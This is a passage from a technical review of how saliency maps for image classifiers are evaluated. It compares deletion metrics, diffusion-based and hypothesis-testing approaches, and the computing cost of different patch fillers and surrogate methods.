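| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the constant filler, the ranking of the methods depended almost entirely on how the experimenters ran the test. With the linear filler, retraining hardly changed the ranking, so they dropped retraining and called the resulting test ROAD (remove and debias). The tests agreed much more with the linear filler, but they could still share a bias. In Song and colleagues' experiments, blurring the maps improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons, so a better filler did not remove the bias toward compact masks.

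### Forty versions of one metric

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, ran 40 versions of the deletion metric on 100 ImageNet photographs, combining five fillers, four patch sizes and two ResNet-50 models. They ranked the same attribution methods with each version. Removing the most important patches first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first produced 23. They note that a researcher could promote any method by picking a suitable version of the metric.

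Their explanation starts from the curve for patches removed in random order. Call the area under it R. When the most important patches go first, a perfect map could at best lower the area from R to 0. When the least important go first, it could at best raise the area from R to 1. If a filler ruins the prediction almost immediately, R is close to 0, and the most-important-first test has hardly any room to separate good maps from random ones. If a filler barely disturbs the prediction, the other test has this problem. Blücher and colleagues therefore add the two gains:

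symmetric relevance gain = area with least important first − area with most important first.

The best possible score is 1 with any filler, and a random map scores 0. Across the 40 versions, this measure gave only seven different rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods.

It also prevents the reversal in the three-pixel example. When the filler is zeros, the zero map scores 0.20 and the conditional map 0.07. With the conditional filler they score 0 and −0.03, so the zero map is still ahead, but neither map beats a random ranking.

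The new measure is still circular when used to compare fillers. Blücher's team made Shapley maps with four fillers and scored each map with all four. The table shows each map's symmetric relevance gain minus that of the map made with the scoring filler, so a negative number means the map scored worse than the matching one.

| Filler used to make the map | Scored with mean colour | Scored with training images | Scored with colours from the image | Scored with simple inpainting |
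|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0 | −0.065 | −0.007 | −0.070 |
| Content from training images | −0.001 | 0 | +0.002 | −0.048 |
| Colours from the same image | −0.011 | −0.061 | 0 | −0.062 |
| Simple inpainting | −0.044 | −0.072 | −0.036 | 0 |

The simple inpainter is a classical algorithm that fills a hole from the surrounding pixel values. The map made with it is clearly the best when the metric uses the same algorithm and the worst in the other three columns. A paper that reported only one column could therefore reach opposite conclusions about conditional fillers, depending on which column it chose.

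A diffusion model might be a fairer scoring filler, since none of these maps were made with one. Blücher and colleagues found that it preserved predictions better than the other fillers when they removed patches at random. For a vision transformer, filling patches by diffusion had nearly the same effect as leaving them out, which adds no content. This is a good argument for diffusion fillers, although a filler can also preserve predictions by restoring what the experimenter removed. When the most important patches were removed first and filled by diffusion, Shapley maps made with training images beat a random ranking by 0.22, and those made with the mean colour beat it by 0.20.

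### Asking for the second choice

The Stable Diffusion metric in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, from April 2025, works as follows:

1. Average the attribution map over patches of 16 by 16 pixels and select the top 10 per cent.
2. Let Stable Diffusion refill them, with the name of the classifier's second choice as the prompt.
3. If the classifier now picks that class, give the map a weight between 0 and 1. Otherwise give it 0.
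4. Repeat with larger shares, up to 50 per cent.

The prediction has to change to a specific, plausible class, so a map's score doesn't improve when masking makes the classifier label a photograph "jigsaw puzzle". But the metric works only if Stable Diffusion can draw the classifier's second-choice class, so the researchers generated 20 pictures of every ImageNet class and kept the classes for which the classifier recognized at least half. That left 661 of the 1,000 classes for two convolutional networks and 704 for a vision transformer.

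The older metrics, which use deletion, blurring or mean colour, all rank SmoothGrad first on every convolutional network. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Under the new metric, Grad-CAM or FullGrad ranks first. The researchers suspect that replacing SmoothGrad's scattered pixels with a crude filler pushes images out of distribution. The control experiments on random removal make this plausible, but averaging over patches also suits coarse maps like Grad-CAM's better than scattered ones.

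They support their metric by showing that it separates real maps from random ones. On a scale where the methods' scores run from 0 to 1, the average distance from the random map for ResNet-50 was 0.49 with their metric and 0.43 with blurring, the best older metric. On the vision transformer, blurring was slightly ahead, at 0.59 to 0.57. Some of this separation comes from the weight in step 3. To compute it, they run the attribution method again on the altered image and check how many of its top pixels lie in the refilled patches or were already important for the new class. A method that marked the centre of every image would get full weight whenever the class changed. Random maps would get a weight of at most about 0.19 on average at the 10 per cent step, if they are drawn afresh each time.

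They also asked 22 people to choose between the map their metric ranked highest and the one an older metric ranked highest. The participants strongly favoured the new metric's map. However, they judged how well a map fitted the image and the predicted class, which they could do without knowing what the classifier uses.

### Testing patches for significance

Burns, Thomason and Tansey (*Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, 2020) replace the ranking with a yes-or-no decision about each patch. They test whether the class score on the real image is higher than expected if the patch had come from the filler. They aim to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected patches that are selected wrongly.

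The full version draws K fillers for a patch and computes

p-value = (1 + number of fillers with a class score at least as high as the original) / (K + 1).

If none of 99 fillers reaches the original score, the p-value is 0.01. A standard correction then accounts for testing many patches.

Drawing that many fillers from a neural inpainter takes too long, so Burns and colleagues also designed a test that needs one filler per patch. Let z be the original class score minus the score with the filler. If a patch is unimportant, z is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore indicates how many large positive values arose by chance. The test selects every patch with z ≥ z\*, where z\* is the smallest threshold that satisfies

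(1 + number of patches with z ≤ −z\*) / (number of patches with z ≥ z\*) ≤ α.

This test selected 72 of the 222 hand-drawn boxes on 50 ImageNet photographs, with α = 0.2. By the formula, at most 13 boxes had an equally large change in the opposite direction.

The guarantee requires the classifier to respond to the real content of an unimportant patch as it would to another draw from the filler. It also requires the values of z to be independent, which is unlikely for patches of the same photograph. For several independent images with at most N patches each, Burns and colleagues prove a weaker limit of N × α on the false discovery rate. With 222 boxes in 50 photographs, at least one photograph had five or more, so the limit is at least 5 × 0.2 = 1, which no rate can exceed anyway. But in simulations with known answers, the false discovery rate never exceeded 0.212 for a target of 0.2.

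A perfect conditional filler would make the test useless, because the original patch would always be one more draw from the same distribution and every selected patch would be a false discovery. The test finds objects because the inpainter tends to fill boxes with background, so it works more like the healthy-tissue fillers for medical scans than like the averaging formula.

The test also selects patches that the inpainter fills badly. In a photograph of an airship, replacing the airship lowered the class probability from 0.970 to 0.052. Replacing a piece of empty sky with an unrealistic fill lowered it to 0.811, and the test selected both. Users can discount the sky result after looking at the fill, which a heatmap alone doesn't show.

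The selection was moderately sensitive to the exact position of the boxes. Burns and colleagues shifted 169 automatically chosen boxes by one pixel in each of the four diagonal directions and compared the selections. The number of boxes in both of two selections, divided by the number in at least one, averaged 0.749. If each run selects about 50 boxes, as the original did, two runs share about 43.

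### Claims that survive a change of scoring filler

PatchSampler outperformed the Gaussian conditional whether the scoring filler was gray or an inpainter. Researchers have scored few other results about fillers both ways. The gains from inpainting in occlusion, LIME and meaningful perturbation also held on a metric that uses gray, but no similar result supports FIDO's lead with the GAN in the removal test.

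The scores only partly support the claim by Blücher and colleagues that Shapley maps are more faithful than gradient-based ones. With simple inpainting as the scoring filler, even their worst Shapley map had a symmetric relevance gain of 0.40, compared with 0.35 for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and needs much less computation. With diffusion as the scoring filler, LRP's gain over a random ranking was 0.21, compared with 0.20 for Shapley maps made with the mean colour. PDA scored below LRP with both fillers, at 0.33 with simple inpainting and 0.18 with diffusion.

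## Computing cost of each kind of filler

For methods that score one patch at a time, the cost of a map is roughly

time per map = positions × samples × (time to draw one filler + time for one classifier pass) + training time / number of maps.

A classifier pass is one run of the network on one image. The last term divides the time spent training a filler model among all the maps that use it. Below, a "reported" time is one that researchers measured, and a "calculated" time comes from this formula.

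A full map with prediction difference analysis (PDA) requires ten samples at each of 46,225 positions, or 462,250 classifier passes. Zintgraf and colleagues reported average times per image of 20 minutes for AlexNet, 30 for GoogLeNet and 70 for VGG, using a graphics card and 2017 software.

The classifier has to process every filled image, whatever the filler. Patches cut from other photographs require the same 462,250 classifier passes as Gaussian samples, and save only the time spent sampling from the Gaussian. A gray square requires a tenth as many passes, because every sample would be identical.

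### What the Gaussian draw adds

Zhou and Kainz (2018), in *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results*, timed filler sampling and classification separately. Drawing 501,760 Gaussian fillers took about five minutes on a desktop processor. They timed the classifiers on a Tesla K80 graphics card, in batches of 160 images. The count of 501,760 assumes a patch at every pixel, so the table scales their timings down to 462,250 samples.

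| Network | Whole map, reported by Zintgraf and colleagues | Classifier passes, calculated | Gaussian draws, calculated | Share of draws in the calculated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 20 min | 16 min | 4.6 min | 22% |
| GoogLeNet | 30 min | 31 min | 4.6 min | 13% |
| VGG-16 | 70 min | 159 min | 4.6 min | 3% |

The calculated totals are close to the reported times for AlexNet and GoogLeNet. The total for VGG is more than twice the reported time, perhaps because the graphics cards differed.

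The draws may take longer than the table shows. Zhou and Kainz describe samples of 100 values, but a colour patch has 300 values, and Zintgraf's released code draws each colour channel separately. If the five minutes covered only one channel, the draws for all three would take about 14 minutes, or 46 per cent of the AlexNet total and 8 per cent of the VGG total.

The program can avoid most of this time by factorizing the shared conditional covariance only once. Each draw in one channel then multiplies 100 random numbers by a 100 by 100 matrix, which takes 10,000 multiplications. A full map needs about 14 billion multiplications, roughly as many as VGG-16 performs on a single image. Software overhead therefore probably accounts for most of the measured five minutes, and a well-written Gaussian filler should take little more time than filling with patches from other photographs.

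### Inpainters and diffusion models

With a neural inpainter, filling takes most of the computing time. Agarwal and Nguyen report that DeepFill takes 0.2 seconds per fill on one graphics card and 1.5 seconds without one. Their sliding patch has 66 × 66 = 4,356 positions, so inpainting alone takes about 14.5 minutes per map on the card, or 1.8 hours without it (calculated). At GoogLeNet's speed of 4 milliseconds per pass, the classifier would add only 17 seconds.

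The estimate of 14.5 minutes is probably too high, because the 0.2 seconds applies to images of 512 by 512 pixels and the experiments used 256 by 256. If the time is proportional to the number of pixels, inpainting would take under four minutes. DeepFill gives the same result each time, but an equally fast inpainter whose results varied would take ten times as long to produce ten samples.

A diffusion model has to run its network many times for each fill. If it uses 250 noise levels, with the ten rounds per level that RePaint uses, and each network run takes 0.02 seconds on one graphics card, one fill takes 2,500 runs, or 50 seconds. This estimate uses assumed values rather than a published timing because speed varies so much between models and cards.

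| Map | Fills | Time at 50 seconds per fill | Time at 0.08 seconds per fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 by 66 positions, one sample | 4,356 | 2.5 days | 6 minutes |
| 66 by 66 positions, ten samples | 43,560 | 25 days | 58 minutes |
| Full PDA, ten samples | 462,250 | 268 days | 10 hours |

The last column is for a hypothetical few-step diffusion model that needs only four network runs per fill. Such a model would make these maps practical to compute, but its fillers might not follow the right distribution. In the two-pixel example, dropping RePaint's repeated rounds changed the score from 0.2 to 0.5. Anyone who uses a few-step sampler for attribution should first compare its fillers with those from a slower one.

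### Savings that leave the map unchanged

The network can process many filled images in one batch, which uses the graphics card more efficiently without changing any score. Memory limits the batch size. Zhou and Kainz could fit at most 160 images at a time for VGG-16, but they note that a smaller network such as AlexNet could use much larger batches and finish a map within minutes.

An analyst comparing several classifiers can store the fillers and reuse them, since they depend on the image and the mask but not on the classifier. With a diffusion model, this would save nearly all the computation for every map of the same image after the first. All 462,250 patches for one image take up about 139 megabytes uncompressed (calculated).

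### Fewer positions

If the patch moved three pixels at a time instead of one, PDA would evaluate 72 × 72 = 5,184 positions, about a ninth as many. GoogLeNet's running time would fall from 30 minutes to a little over three (calculated). Overlapping patches already blur the map made with one-pixel steps, so the loss of detail is probably small. But each pixel's score would be noisier, because it would average over about 11 patches instead of 100.

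Superpixels reduce the number of classifier passes much further. Seo and colleagues needed only 62 and reported about five seconds per map for GoogLeNet on a GTX 1080. That is 360 times faster than the 30 minutes for PDA, although the number of passes fell by a factor of about 7,500. At 4 milliseconds each, 62 passes would take a quarter of a second, so most of the five seconds probably goes on other steps, such as dividing the image into superpixels, and a faster classifier would hardly help. The method also loses detail within each superpixel, and its background-coloured filler isn't conditioned on the surroundings.

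Mask search replaces the sweep over positions with an optimization. Chang and colleagues report that FIDO takes about one minute per image on one graphics card to run its 300 batches, or 0.2 seconds per batch. If they measured this with DeepFill, a whole batch took no longer than the single fill that Agarwal and Nguyen timed, which would be another sign that 14.5 minutes is too high for the sliding patch. The search needs access to the classifier's gradients, and its output depends on the penalty for mask size.

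LIME's computing time doesn't depend on the number of positions either, because the analyst chooses how many random masks to use. Inpainting with DeepFill takes 3.3 minutes for 1,000 masks (calculated).

### Are ten samples enough?

Zintgraf and colleagues saw no benefit from more than ten samples, and Yi and colleagues chose eight, but Zhou and Kainz consider ten a source of error. For one random image and patch position, Zhou and Kainz plotted the difference between PDA's averaged probability and their own sampling-free estimate. The difference fluctuated strongly when PDA used only a few samples.

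Both views can be right. Overlap between patches averages out much of the noise in individual scores, but it doesn't remove the bias that comes from taking the logarithm of a noisy average. In the earlier example of a lesion with a visible rim, the classifier returned 0.9 for nine fillers out of ten and 0.1 for the tenth. The correct weight of evidence was 0.98, but estimates from ten random fillers average 0.86, and estimates from a single filler average 0.63 (calculated). Averaging over more patches with the same distribution would bring the score closer to 0.86, not 0.98. The bias is largest where the classifier's output varies most between fillers, so ten samples may be enough for a Gaussian filling a patch of blue sky but not for a diffusion model that sometimes restores an eye.

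### One pass on the average filler

Zhou and Kainz propose a faster method that fills each patch with the mean of the Gaussian conditional and runs the classifier once per patch. This needs a tenth as many passes, and they measured a speed-up of about ten times. By calculation, a full map for GoogLeNet would take about three minutes.

The first of two steps in justifying the change is to replace the ordinary average of the probabilities with a normalized geometric mean. This means raising each filler's class probabilities to the power of that filler's own probability, multiplying the results across all the fillers, and rescaling so that the classes sum to one. For an ordinary classifier, this gives exactly the same result as averaging the raw class scores and converting them to probabilities once.

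They then average the pixels instead of the class scores. Moving the average through a linear layer causes no error, but moving it through the nonlinear layers in between does. A ReLU, a common nonlinear unit, returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. If the input is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output is 0.40, but the output for the average input is 0.

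Zhou and Kainz argue that such errors are small when the inputs vary little, but their published upper bound for units that take the largest of k inputs doesn't show this. It contains a log k term that remains even when the inputs don't vary, because the derivation fixes a free parameter at 1. Choosing the best value instead gives a bound of σ√(2 log k), where σ is the largest standard deviation among the inputs. This bound shrinks to zero as σ does, which repairs the argument, but errors may still accumulate over many layers.

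As a check, they filled one fixed patch position in 200 images with 500 samples each and compared AlexNet's average probability with its output for the mean filler. The difference was very close to zero for more than half of the images. This is a weak test because that one position may contain only background in many photographs. The hard cases are patches like the zebra's flank, with its two opposite stripe patterns.

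The faster method's maps looked cleaner than PDA's. In a photograph of a woman in a swimsuit, PDA gave the highest scores to the wall beside her, but the faster method didn't. When the researchers replaced the exact mean with the mean of ten random draws as the filler, the high scores on the wall returned. They attribute this to sampling error. The classifier may also have responded to the grain that Gaussian samples add to a smooth wall, and more samples wouldn't fix that.

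Zhou and Kainz also tried the gradient shortcut that Uchiyama and colleagues use for video, but found the resulting maps too noisy to interpret.

### Surrogates that learn the average

A surrogate network avoids sampling by predicting the classifier's average output directly. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* trains one by hiding random parts of real examples and minimizing

surrogate loss = (classifier's output on the full input − surrogate's output on the visible part)².

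In the two-pixel example with f = x₁, suppose the surrogate is given only x₂ = 1. The classifier's output averages 0.8 over training images with that value, so predicting 0.8 minimizes the average squared error. The surrogate therefore learns the conditional average without generating any pixels.

The paper compares the surrogate with a variational autoencoder that samples the hidden features. On survey data with ten yes-or-no features, the researchers could calculate the lowest possible mean squared error, 0.0436. The surrogate reached 0.0441 and the sampler 0.0536. On handwritten digits, the only images they tried, the surrogate's error was 0.0121 and the sampler's was 0.0257. The surrogate also needed roughly a tenth as many model evaluations as the sampler for the same precision. But every new classifier needs a new surrogate, whereas one sampler can serve all classifiers for the same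 kind of data.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, add another network, the explainer, that outputs the Shapley values of all patches at once. During training, they choose a random image and a random set of visible patches, and adjust the explainer so that

sum of the visible patches' scores ≈ surrogate's output for those patches − surrogate's output with nothing visible.

The experiment used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a 14 by 14 grid of patches and a Tesla V100 graphics card. KernelSHAP is the standard method for estimating Shapley values separately for each image.

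| Method | Training, reported | 1,000 maps, reported | One map, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, zero filler | none | 1,090 min | 65 s |
| KernelSHAP with the surrogate | 73 min | 586 min | 35 s |
| FastSHAP | 146 min | 0.04 min | 0.002 s |

After about 134 images (calculated), FastSHAP has saved enough time over KernelSHAP with a zero filler to make up for its training time. On CIFAR-10, where training took 694 minutes, this takes about 1,500 images. FastSHAP is therefore better suited to a hospital that explains every scan than to a researcher who wants to examine a dozen photographs.

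Surrogates are fast, but their results are harder to check. Jethani and colleagues could compare FastSHAP with accurate Shapley values on tabular data but not on images, where computing those values was infeasible. A surrogate also produces no filled image, so a user can't see its errors. When an inpainter fills a piece of sky badly, the user can see the mistake and discount the score.

The result also depends on the training data. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, argue that existing on-manifold methods, including those based on conditional averages, rely too heavily on the data distribution and can give misleading explanations. They prefer to restrict where the analyst evaluates the model. Their objection applies to any accurate conditional filler, but a surrogate makes the dependence harder to inspect.

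A surrogate could also speed up PDA, since it needs no samples and only one pass per position. The analyst would have to compare the surrogate's outputs on the masked and full images. If the full-image output came from the original classifier instead, any general disagreement between the two networks would affect the score of every patch.

InstaSHAP (Enouen and Liu, 2025) trains an additive model whose parts are the Shapley values, so one forward pass gives both the prediction and the importance map. Each part receives only its own patch, whereas FastSHAP's explainer receives the whole image when it scores a patch. The additive model therefore can't represent an eye that matters only when the other eye is hidden.

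On photographs of 200 bird species, an ordinary network was right 65.0 per cent of the time and the additive model 33.2 per cent. Giving each part of the additive model a block of three by three patches raised its accuracy to only 46.8 per cent. The map is fast to compute and fits the additive model by construction, but it is a poor guide to the original network because the two models differ so much in accuracy.

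### Transformers that leave patches out

With a vision transformer, the analyst can leave patches out instead of filling them. Removing each of the 196 patches of a 224-pixel image in turn takes 196 passes, or less than a second at 4 milliseconds per pass (calculated).

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* tested how this affects LIME. The researchers made maps with eight different fill colours and compared the highest-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the maps agreed barely more than random ones. The transformer's maps were necessarily identical, since dropping patches involves no colour. In a more informative test, the researchers removed the highest-ranked patches and counted how often the prediction changed. Removing the patches ranked highest by the transformer's own LIME maps changed its predictions more often than using random maps, while for ResNet-50 both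 kinds of map changed predictions about as often.

The researchers also retrained ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches blacked out. This reduced the problem considerably, but any retraining produces a different classifier. A surrogate partly avoids this because it learns to reproduce the original classifier's outputs instead of the correct labels.

Dropping patches works only with transformers and only on the fixed grid of patches. It also doesn't compute the average in the PDA formula. A transformer trained only on complete images isn't trained to estimate that average, so its output on a partial image may be sensible but still differ from the correct conditional value.

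### Costs side by side

The times below come from different graphics cards, so only large differences are meaningful. Calculated times for the sliding-patch, marginal, mean-filler and dropped-patch rows assume 4 milliseconds per classifier pass.

| Filler or method | Training needed | Time per map | What it samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray square, 66 by 66 positions | None | 17 s, calculated | One fixed value |
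| Patches from other images, full PDA | None | 31 min, calculated | The marginal distribution |
| Gaussian conditional, full PDA | A quick fit to small patches | 20 to 70 min, reported | An approximate conditional given a narrow frame |
| Mean of the Gaussian conditional | The same fit | 3 min, calculated | Nothing, as it uses only the mean |
| Background colour in superpixels | None | 5 s, reported | A normal distribution around the border colour |
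| DeepFill, 66 by 66 positions | A GAN, which analysts can download | Up to 15 min, calculated | One plausible fill per mask |
| FIDO mask search | The same GAN, if used | 1 min, reported | One fill per random mask |
| Diffusion, 66 by 66 positions, ten samples | A diffusion model | 25 days at 2,500 runs per fill, 58 min at four; calculated from assumed speeds | An approximate conditional given the whole visible image |
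| FastSHAP | 2.4 hours on Imagenette, for each classifier | 0.002 s, calculated from 1,000 maps | Nothing, as it learns the conditional average |
| InstaSHAP | An additive model | One forward pass | Nothing, as it learns the conditional average |
| Dropped patches in a transformer | None | Under 1 s, calculated | Nothing, as the network sees fewer patches |
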